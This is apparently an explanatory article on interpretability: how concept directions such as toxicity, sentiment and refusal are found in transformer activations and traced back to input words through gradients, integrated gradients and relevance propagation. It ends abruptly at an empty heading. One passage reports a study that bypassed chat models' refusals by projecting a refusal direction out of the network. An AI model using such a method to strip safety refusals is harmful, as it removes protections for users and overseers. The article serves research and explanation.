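# Tracing a Concept Inside a Transformer Back to the Input

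## Transformers, concept directions and attribution

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and transforms those lists through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as toxicity and truthfulness, correspond to directions in the space of activations. The further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept seems to be present, so researchers can detect the concept inside a model while it processes a text. Attribution methods are used for the separate task of finding which words in the text caused the concept to appear.

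Suppose a moderator's note begins *The harassment report included: "You are an idiot." The platform*. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use a sentence of this form and point out that a model may continue it harmlessly, with "removed", while its activations still carry the toxicity of the quotation. The note mentions an insult without using it, and software has long had trouble distinguishing the two. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on replies that quote hateful statements to rebut them. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, mistook mention for use in 20% of the hate-speech cases, and the toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals. When a toxicity detector inside a model reacts to the moderator's note,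 it therefore matters whether the insult, the word "harassment" or something else triggered it.

### One sentence through the network

The model first looks up each token of the note in a table that stores one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The note becomes a sequence of these vectors, one at each position. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open model on which Palit and colleagues did most of their work, each vector has 2,304 entries.

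From then on every position keeps a running vector, its residual stream. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), and each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. Nothing overwrites anything. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the vector at position i after any number of layers is therefore a plain sum:

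xᵢ = embedding of token i + all attention outputs so far at i + all MLP outputs so far at i

Most tracing methods rest on this, because one can split a sum into its terms.

Attention is the only place where content moves between positions. It runs in several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how well the two match, and the softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to one:

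aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

where dₖ is the length of a key vector. The head then adds to position i the mixture

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where M is a fixed matrix, the product of the head's value and output matrices. Queries and keys determine where the content comes from; M determines which content travels. In models that generate text, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. "Platform" can take up content from "idiot", and never the reverse.

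The MLP block works on one position at a time. In most recent models it has a gate. The block multiplies its input by two different matrices, passes one result through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and maps the product back to the width of the stream. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) gives one variant as

W_down(GELU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

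with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and GELU for the nonlinear function. The SwiGLU block common in today's models has the same form with a different function, SiLU. An entry of the product comes out large only when both factors are large, so a gated block can respond to a conjunction, such as an insult inside quotation marks. That is useful to the model and awkward for anyone who wants to divide the credit between the two.

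Normalisation comes before each block. RMSNorm, the usual choice now, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. Because of the division, if one token's content makes the vector longer, every other contribution to the block's input shrinks. Many methods freeze the divisor at its value from the actual run, which makes the operation linear.

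*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the architecture of Llama-style models, which use RMSNorm, attention and a SwiGLU block, with residual connections around both the attention and SwiGLU blocks. After the last layer, the model applies a final RMSNorm and a matrix that turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Some newer designs differ, such as those with hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams and mix them. The main configuration in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) has four streams. The simple running sum needs adjusting for these models, but the Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models used in most tracing experiments have a single stream.

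### How a concept comes to be a direction

Treating high-level concepts as linear directions is standard practice, according to *Don't Ask* (2026), and there are several ways to get one. The simplest is a difference of means. Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, run the model on both sets, record the activation at one layer and position, and subtract:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

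For toxicity, Palit and colleagues used 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 non-toxic paraphrases from a dataset that pairs the two to keep the topic the same. They recorded the activation at the last token and scaled v to length one.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same activations. In its logistic-regression form, it computes a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−w · x)), and training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels. The trained weight vector w is the direction, and it is often close to the difference of means. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) derived a sentiment direction both ways in the first layer of GPT-2 small and found a cosine similarity of 99.1% between the two. A direction found by clustering, without labels, had a similarity of 83.1% to the difference of means.

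In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use a prompt template that names the concept and asks the model to consider how much of it is in a given text. They then fit a linear model to the resulting activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. The probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they use. The simplest design in the paper's comparison averages w · x over all positions in the prompt.

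One can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the residual stream during a run, x ← x + αv, which makes v a steering vector. Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction in the first layer. The continuations became increasingly negative but stayed mostly coherent. One can also remove a direction. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions and bypassed chat models' refusals by projecting that direction out of every component's output.

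Sparse features reverse the procedure, since nobody names the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + Σₖ hₖ dₖ, with hₖ = ReLU(eₖ · x + cₖ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The dictionary has more entries than x has dimensions, but a penalty during training keeps all but a few of the hₖ at zero on any one token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "insults about intelligence". Each feature has a direction dₖ, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation, and a direction eₖ, which it uses to detect the feature and which is needed to explain why the feature became active.

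### The concept score and its causes

All these recipes end in a vector v, and the concept score is the dot product

S = v · x

for the activation x at a stated layer and position. (How to choose the two is a problem of its own.) For the moderator's note, x could be the activation at "platform" in layer 22, where Palit and colleagues take their toxicity readings in Gemma-2-2B. The number has no natural unit. In their ablation tests the average toxicity score before any intervention was 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, so a score means something only in comparison with others from the same model, layer and direction.

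Since x is a sum, S is exactly the sum of the dot products of v with the embedding, each attention output and each MLP output at that position. Computing these takes very little work, and might show that one MLP block in layer 15 supplied most of the score. But it doesn't trace the score back to the input words, because that block's output depended on what attention had already brought to "platform". That in turn depended on the activations at earlier positions, which were themselves the result of earlier computation.

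The probe's accuracy does not show which words in a new text raised S. The probe is trained only to separate two sets of texts, so any input that produces a similar activation can also give a high S. The insult may have raised it, or the phrase "harassment report" may have, because the model represents talk of abuse and abuse itself in similar ways. Training on paired texts makes the second explanation less likely in general, but does not rule it out for a particular text.

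*Don't Ask* points out another gap, which is that a probe can be highly accurate on a direction the model never uses. Steering experiments address this by testing how the direction affects later computation. But even if adding a direction by hand has strong effects downstream, that is no evidence about which words activate it in ordinary text.

### Why the score peaks in the wrong place

Highlighting the tokens at the positions where S is highest may work in the first layer or two. In later layers, attention has mixed information between positions, so a high S at one position may come from tokens elsewhere in the input.

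Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how BERT, an early transformer, blends information from different tokens. They did this by calculating how sensitive each activation was to each input token. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the end. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest single contributor at 30% of positions. Yet a learned linear map could recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer activations, so a vector can remain recognisable as "platform" even when most of what shaped it came from other tokens. The same blending happens in today's models, but the percentages do not transfer to them, because BERT attends in both directions and the measure is only one of several.

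Sentiment is one example of how this affects a concept score. Tigges and colleagues found that in "Don't doubt it", the score at "doubt" starts out negative and turns positive within ten layers of GPT-2 small, because content from "Don't" has reached it. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the scores flipped, depending on how they derived the direction. They also found that sentiment collects at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own, such as commas. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%.

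Information about the preceding text often seems to collect at punctuation. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations of a single token. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the decoder did best with determiners and punctuation, while nouns were among the worst. So the full stop after "idiot" could hold more information about the quotation than "idiot" does.

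This may not hold in every model, so where the insult's content gathers needs to be tested in each one. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles and swapped the activation at the first full stop for one from a different puzzle. In a DeepSeek model, the answer followed the swapped-in puzzle about 60% of the time at layer 4, against about 20% at neighbouring layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but the swap had little effect in Gemma. The earlier study measured what someone could recover from a token, while this one measured what the model's answer depends on, so only this one is evidence about causes.

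### Target, gradient and baseline

Attribution divides responsibility for a single number, called the target. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as one score per input position, which is signed if the method distinguishes tokens that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. The target in that paper is a prediction, and tracing a concept uses S instead. Components inside the network, such as heads and MLP blocks, can also receive scores.

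The most direct method is to delete "idiot", run the model again and measure how far S falls. This requires a separate run for each token, and the shortened sentence may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

The gradient takes less compute, because it needs only one backward pass through the network. For each number in the input, it gives the rate at which S would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. These rates measure sensitivity rather than contribution. The usual way to convert them into contributions is to take the dot product of each token's gradient with its embedding, a method known as gradient × input.

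Gradients fail to measure a word's contribution where the target has levelled off. Suppose S rises to 10 as the strength of the insult goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 10 up to full strength, 1. The gradient at full strength is zero, so gradient × input gives "idiot" no credit, even though removing the insult would lower S by 10. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over strengths from 0 to 1.

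The zero in that example is a baseline, the reference for measuring a contribution. It could be an all-zero vector, a filler token, or a matched sentence, and the attribution depends on the choice. Integrated gradients multiplies each token's average gradient by the difference between its actual and baseline embeddings. If the baseline is the same note with "artist" in place of "idiot", "harassment report" gets exactly zero because it is identical in both, even though it may well have helped to raise S. The comparison explains only why this note scores higher than the baseline note.

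### Down from the concept, or up from the tokens

There are two orders in which to do the tracing. One begins with the concept. Take v at the probe's layer, find the outputs that have a large dot product with it, work out what in their own inputs was responsible, and continue down to the embeddings. For an attention head, leaving normalisation aside, the step is a single line of algebra:

v · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (Mᵀv) · xⱼ

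With the attention weights frozen, Mᵀv is the direction to look for at position j, as v was at position i. If a head at "platform" gives "idiot" a large weight, and the activation at "idiot" has a large dot product with Mᵀv, then this head carried toxicity from the insult to the probe. Palit and colleagues also work backward, from the probe score through sparse features.

The other order starts with the tokens. It attributes each embedding to its token and tracks each token's contribution separately through the layers, so that the activation at every position is a sum of parts, one from each input token. Attention mixes the parts according to its weights. MLP blocks need a rule for dividing their nonlinear output among the parts. The concept is used only at the end, when one takes the dot product of v with the part from "idiot", the part from "harassment", and so on.

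Zou and colleagues use "top-down" for research that studies whole representations, in contrast to "bottom-up" work on neurons and circuits. Neither order of tracing is quite "top-down" in this sense. Someone who accepts their view and starts with a concept direction can still trace it in either order.

In a purely linear network, the downward and upward orders give the same answer. With two layers A and B, the downward order computes (vᵀB)A applied to the input and the upward order computes vᵀ applied to B(A applied to the input), which is the same product with the brackets moved. In a transformer, this equality fails at the softmax, the gates and the normalisation divisors, where every method needs a rule for what to freeze and how to share out the rest. Even with everything frozen, a downward pass explains one concept at every layer it crosses, while an upward pass yields parts that one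 can compare with any concept direction at the layer it reaches.

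## Turning a concept into a number that can be traced

A trace in any order explains a single number, which the researcher must choose first. To ask precisely why the model represented the moderator's note as toxic, the researcher must fix a vector v, a layer, a position (or a rule for combining positions) and something to compare the score with. The same tracing method might attribute one number mainly to "idiot" and another to "harassment report", and both traces could be right.

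### Which vector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared several recipes on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The test passages included hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that should not count as the concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. They also added each vector to the activations while the model followed instructions. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, with high marks only for those that were fluent, relevant and about the concept.

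| Source of the vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse feature, picked by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, picked on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means and the probe are statistically tied as detectors. Much of the sparse features' poor performance seems to come from their labels. The benchmark took its concepts from automatically written feature labels and first tested the feature that carried each label. Choosing instead the feature that best separated the training examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Anyone who wants to trace toxicity through a sparse feature should therefore test the feature on labelled texts before relying on its label.

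A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes all these figures less impressive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training passages that had the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the ones that lacked it, so a detector could improve its score just by recognizing which model wrote each passage. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits how much this shortcut can help.

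### Probes that read a correlate

The earlier worry that a toxicity probe may partly respond to talk of abuse applies to probes for any concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how large the problem can be, using an image classifier and 148 visual concepts. For "horse", they trained a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more horse-free images until it had wrongly labelled 50 as horses, and used those 50 as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its positive examples contained a horse. Across all concepts, probes trained this way classified 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, while the directions for sink and toilet, two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

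This was not a language model, and 100 training images is few. But the same problem arises in tracing too. A faithful trace of such a toxicity direction will attribute it to "harassment report", and the reader may conclude that the tracing method has failed.

Researchers use control tasks to check what a probe's accuracy is worth. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can only do well by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one:

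- A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0.
- A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

We can infer little about ELMo from the more powerful probe's high accuracy, because that probe could learn nearly anything. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Another is the convenience of having a single direction to trace.

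*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on the random task does not depend on the probe alone. When its experiments replaced a trained model with a randomly initialised one, accuracy on the random tags fell substantially, so the trained model's activations must have been helping with that task too. The more serious limitation for tracing is that the random task can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that relies on a correlate of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. A probe meant to detect horses that instead detects fields and fences would still pass the selectivity test, because it uses information that is in the activations.

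A control must account for a correlate to test whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

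A probe can also be compared with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for test questions that leaked into training data, requires both this comparison and a random-label control. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a factual question or answer it wrongly, and compared them with classifiers that used the question's words, year, length, subject area and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

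For the toxicity direction, the equivalent would be a classifier that counts abusive words and words about abuse. If this classifier matched the probe, the direction could still be worth tracing, but describing it as detecting toxicity in any deeper sense would be unjustified.

### Which layer

Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing a layer. In ELMo, the first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe score well but isn't much evidence about grammar.

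The meaning of a direction can also change with depth. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 sparse features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B and gave each feature two scores, both based on the output words that its direction most resembles. The input score is the share of the feature's strongly activating tokens that are among those words. The output score measures how much more likely amplifying the feature makes those words. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between scored low on both. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 makes the model write about hair, although the tokens that activate it are not words for hair.

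A toxicity score from a late layer may partly measure what the model is about to write. At "platform" in the moderator's note, the model may be about to write "removed", and a direction tied to its output could score low there even though the insult is in the text. Using an earlier layer can reduce this problem, and it leaves fewer blocks for the trace to cross. But if the layer is too early, the model may not yet have combined the words into the concept.

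### Which position

Researchers often take the last token, since it can draw on everything before it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) shows how much the choice of token can matter. The researchers extracted vectors for 512 concepts from Llama 3.1 8B at each of the four formatting tokens that end a chat prompt. Vectors from the marker that opens the assistant's header steered the model towards 74.5% of the fears in the set, compared with 9% to 12% for vectors from the three tokens after it. For moods, the opening marker had a lower success rate than the marker that closes the header, at 72.5% compared with 99%. These steering results don't show which position is best for detecting a concept, but they do show that vectors for the same concept can be quite different a token or two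 apart.

One can also pool scores over the whole text. With the mean,

S = (1/n) Σᵢ v · xᵢ

a trace starts at all n positions at once, with an equal share of v at each. The maximum is

S = maxᵢ v · xᵢ

and its trace starts only at the highest-scoring position. This creates a trap for deletion tests, because removing a word may move the maximum to another position. The test then compares scores at two different places, while a gradient computed on the original text follows only one. Fixing the position beforehand avoids the mismatch. Published descriptions can be unclear on the point: Wu and colleagues define their passage score as a maximum over tokens but describe a mean when they report results.

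In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens carry a reliable signal of a concept. They used several kinds of concept vector to score every token in three image and three text datasets with human labels. They then pooled the token scores into one number to predict whether each image or text contained the concept, choosing the best layer and threshold for each pooling rule on validation data. With linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, taking the maximum score beat every other rule on all six datasets. On GoEmotions, where the concepts are emotions, the maximum had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.45, against 0.28 for the mean and 0.21 for the last token. On PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays, the scores were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.42, in the same order.

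Most tokens in a labelled passage were uninformative. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without it. Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold and found that, for most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of in-concept scores exceeded it. They call these top tokens SuperActivators. Including more tokens added more noise than signal. For sparse features, however, the threshold hardly affected performance, probably because their training already keeps most activations at zero.

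The proposed cause matters for tracing. Suppose an attention head matches queries to keys along v and also writes along v. Leaving out everything else in the layer, the score sᵢ at position i changes as

sᵢ ← sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (γ sᵢ sⱼ)

where λ and γ are the head's strengths in writing and matching. A token that already scores high gives most of its attention to other high-scoring tokens and takes in their scores, so it pulls further ahead. Goldberg and colleagues found heads of roughly this kind for every concept in every model they studied, and disabling them narrowed the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did. If they are right, a SuperActivator is a good place to start a trace, but part of its score came from other words.

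They also replaced v with the average activation of the SuperActivators in the sample, then attributed the similarity between this average and the sample's tokens. With linear probes on Llama, the resulting maps matched human annotations at least as well as the maps for v under all nine attribution methods, on both COCO (images) and PERSUADE. In one photograph, the map for v attributed "person" to jars and pans, while the map for the average concentrated on the person.

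This is useful for finding the object, but an average of whole activations contains everything represented at those tokens, including their grammar and topic, and the attribution explains similarity to all of it. To learn why a deployed toxicity probe fired, we have to use that probe's own score as the target, even if the score also responds to jars and pans.

### Contrast, bias and scale

Suppose the note scores 102 at the chosen layer and ordinary text scores about 90. A method that divides up the full 102 will mostly account for the 90 that ordinary text also gets. Subtracting a contrast prompt's score of about 90 leaves about 12 to explain, and the choice of prompt determines what that difference measures. Using the "artist" version of the note isolates the effect of the insult, while using a bare "You are an idiot." would test whether the reporting frame raises or lowers the score.

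However, subtracting a fixed contrast score from S doesn't change the gradient, so gradient × input gives the same attributions with or without it. The contrast changes the attributions only if the method also uses the contrast run's activations as its baseline.

A trained probe computes w · x + b. The bias b is the same for every text, so it should not be attributed to any token. The concept score leaves b out, but a method that divides the probe's full output among the tokens has to list b separately or spread it over them arbitrarily. Converting the output into a probability p adds another problem, because the slope of p with respect to w · x + b is p(1 − p). This slope is only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Sparse features also lose their gradient when they are inactive, because a feature's activation is exactly zero everywhere below its threshold.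 Explaining why a feature stayed off therefore requires tracing eₖ · x + cₖ, its value before the threshold is applied.

The length of w may be meaningless too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite best solution, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept only the direction of w, and Wu and colleagues also scale their vectors to length one.

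Finally, the activation may come from before or after a normalisation step. After RMSNorm the score is

S = v · (g ⊙ x) / rms(x)

where g holds RMSNorm's learned factors and rms(x) is its divisor. Whether a word should get negative credit for lowering S merely by making x longer is up to the analyst, and freezing the divisor amounts to deciding that it shouldn't. Kazei compared the two versions in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe trained on the stream before the final normalisation separated refusals from wrong answers just as well as one trained after it, but pushing activations along its direction had only half the effect.

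### Evidence, effect and resemblance

Once the target is fixed, one can ask what in the input raised the score. This question is easy to confuse with asking what the model does when someone injects the vector or which output words the vector resembles.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the linear probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but close to the worst for steering. Arad and colleagues found that individual sparse features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. When they discarded features with low output scores, the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546. Features that pass this filter are good for changing the model's output but may be poor indicators of what was in its input.

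The most careful way of following an injected vector through a network is steering attribution, from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The experiments added vectors for words such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Let s be the strength of the injection, A the activation of a sparse feature, and L a measure of the model's answer, such as the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". The feature's share of the effect is

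(∂L/∂A) · (∂A/∂s)

which is large only if the injection changes the feature and the feature changes the answer. Over all the features in one layer, plus the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild, the shares add up to the total effect ∂L/∂s. Because the slopes change with strength, the method averages over strengths from zero to s, as integrated gradients does. Each strength costs about four forward passes, however many features there are.

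When a vector was injected at layer 37, the MLP block in layer 45 stood out in the attribution. Replacing this block's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, which supports that result. But every path in this analysis starts at s, which the experimenters set by hand, so the analysis can't attribute any of the effect to words in the prompt.

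Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated the importance of each connection between components. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing what attention heads pass on, rather than where they attend.

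The study doesn't show that it is safe to freeze attention when tracing refusal back to the prompt. It leaves out everything before the steering layer, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical there, but those earlier layers are where a harmful request would have raised the refusal score. Attention might matter a great deal there in bringing "bomb" and "build" together, even if it matters very little afterwards.

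The remaining method is the logit lens, which treats the vector as a final activation and passes it through the last normalisation and the output matrix to see which tokens get the highest logits. Kazei did this with the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the direction seems to correspond to the opening words of the reply.

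Kazei confirmed the reading by intervening on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, pushing the activation along the direction by about 0.9 times its usual length. The reply then opened with a refusal phrase in 97% of cases, although only 30% were actual refusals.

These results don't show what in the questions led the model to refuse. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all questions of that kind name a year. The year is an obvious possible cause, and "as" doesn't indicate it. It is probably not the only cause, because the probe still beat the best text-only classifier by 9.6 points on post-cutoff questions alone. Measuring how much the year contributed to a particular refusal would require tracing v · x back to the question.

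The logit lens can also fail outright. For one refusal vector v in Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues got tokens such as "httphttps" and the Italian for "disambiguation", even though the vector steered refusal effectively. They had more success when they first passed the vector through individual attention heads, which gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". Ignoring normalisation, they computed Mv, where M is the head's combined value and output matrix, as before. Mv is what the head writes when v is present in its input. Tracing v back to evidence in the input requires Mᵀv instead.

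## Relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and passes it backward through the network. Each layer divides what it receives among its inputs, in portions called relevance, until the whole amount has reached the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues, who designed it for image classifiers. Transformers contain operations that the original rules did not cover, and the variants of LRP differ in their rules for those operations.

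### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer with inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢⱼ computes

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢⱼ

Suppose each output zⱼ has already received relevance Rⱼ from the layers above. Input i contributed xᵢ wᵢⱼ to zⱼ, so LRP gives it the fraction xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ of Rⱼ. An input usually feeds many outputs, and its relevance is the sum of what it gets from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, an output with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2 has z = 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. If its relevance is 8, the input of 2 receives 6/4 of that, or 12, and the input of 1 receives −2/4, or −4, which add up to 8. The second share is negative because that input lowered z.

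For example, if the target were 2z, an output of 4 would have relevance 8. Setting the input of 2 to zero would then lower the target by 12, which equals that input's relevance. Relevance matches the effect of removal in any purely linear network, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

For each output, the fractions add up to one, so the layer passes on as much relevance as it received, a property called conservation. If conservation holds at every layer, the relevance of all the tokens adds up to the target. For a target score of 12, a relevance of 3 on "idiot" then accounts for a quarter of the score. Because some shares are negative, others can exceed the total. Conservation is a weak requirement, since a rule that always gave all the relevance to the last token would satisfy it.

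Dividing by z produces very large shares when large contributions nearly cancel. If the weight of −2 were −5.9 instead, z would be 0.1, and a relevance of 8 would be split into 480 and −472. Implementations therefore add a small number ε, with the same sign as z, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares become 240 and −236, which add up to only 4, so half the relevance is lost. In practice, ε is far smaller.

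Bias terms absorb relevance too. If the layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the bias receives the fraction bⱼ / zⱼ of the relevance at j. Total relevance is still conserved if the bias is counted as an extra input that always equals one, but the tokens' relevance no longer adds up to the target. Arras and colleagues suggest testing the code by setting all biases to zero, since the tokens' relevance should then sum to the target.

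### Normalisation, activation functions and gates

Gradient × input obeys the linear rule automatically. If Rⱼ = zⱼ · ∂S/∂zⱼ, the chain rule gives

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂S/∂zⱼ = Σⱼ (xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

One can therefore check whether gradient × input conserves relevance at each nonlinear operation, and change the rule where it does not. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) did this for normalisation and attention in *XAI for Transformers*.

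Normalisation is the extreme case. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is zero, and gradient × input measures exactly that. For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues showed that the fraction of relevance that survives is

1 − Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε)

where ε is here the small constant inside LayerNorm's square root. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one millionth survives. In a model that normalises before each block, "idiot" would get essentially no credit for anything that the first layer's heads carried away from it.

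They freeze the divisor so that the linear rule applies. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived the same treatment from a Taylor expansion of the normalisation step around zero. Their method, attention-aware LRP, is also called AttnLRP.

An activation function g, such as GELU or SiLU, takes a single number z as input, so the identity rule gives z all of the output's relevance. The result can differ a lot from gradient × input. SiLU has its minimum near z = −1.28, where its value is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. Gradient × input would assign z no relevance there, although the −0.28 still affects the next layer. The identity rule is equivalent to replacing the slope with the ratio g(z)/z. For SiLU, which is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, that means treating the sigmoid as a constant.

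Gates multiply two numbers, a and b. Gradient × input assigns the product's full relevance to both a and b, which doubles the total. AttnLRP assigns half to each. Achtibat and colleagues justify this split with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. If absent factors count as zero, the product is zero until both factors are present, so each receives half the relevance. By the same argument, each of N factors receives 1/N of the relevance.

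Suppose an MLP entry for the moderator's note is the product of two factors, one that detects an insult and one that detects quotation marks. Each factor gets half of the entry's relevance, and the linear rule then carries both halves back to the same residual stream vector. This equal split depends on using zero as the baseline. If a product ab is unusually high because b equals 2, as it does on nearly every text, and a equals 5 when it is usually 0, most people would say that a explains the high value, but the half rule still gives b half the relevance.

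### Attention

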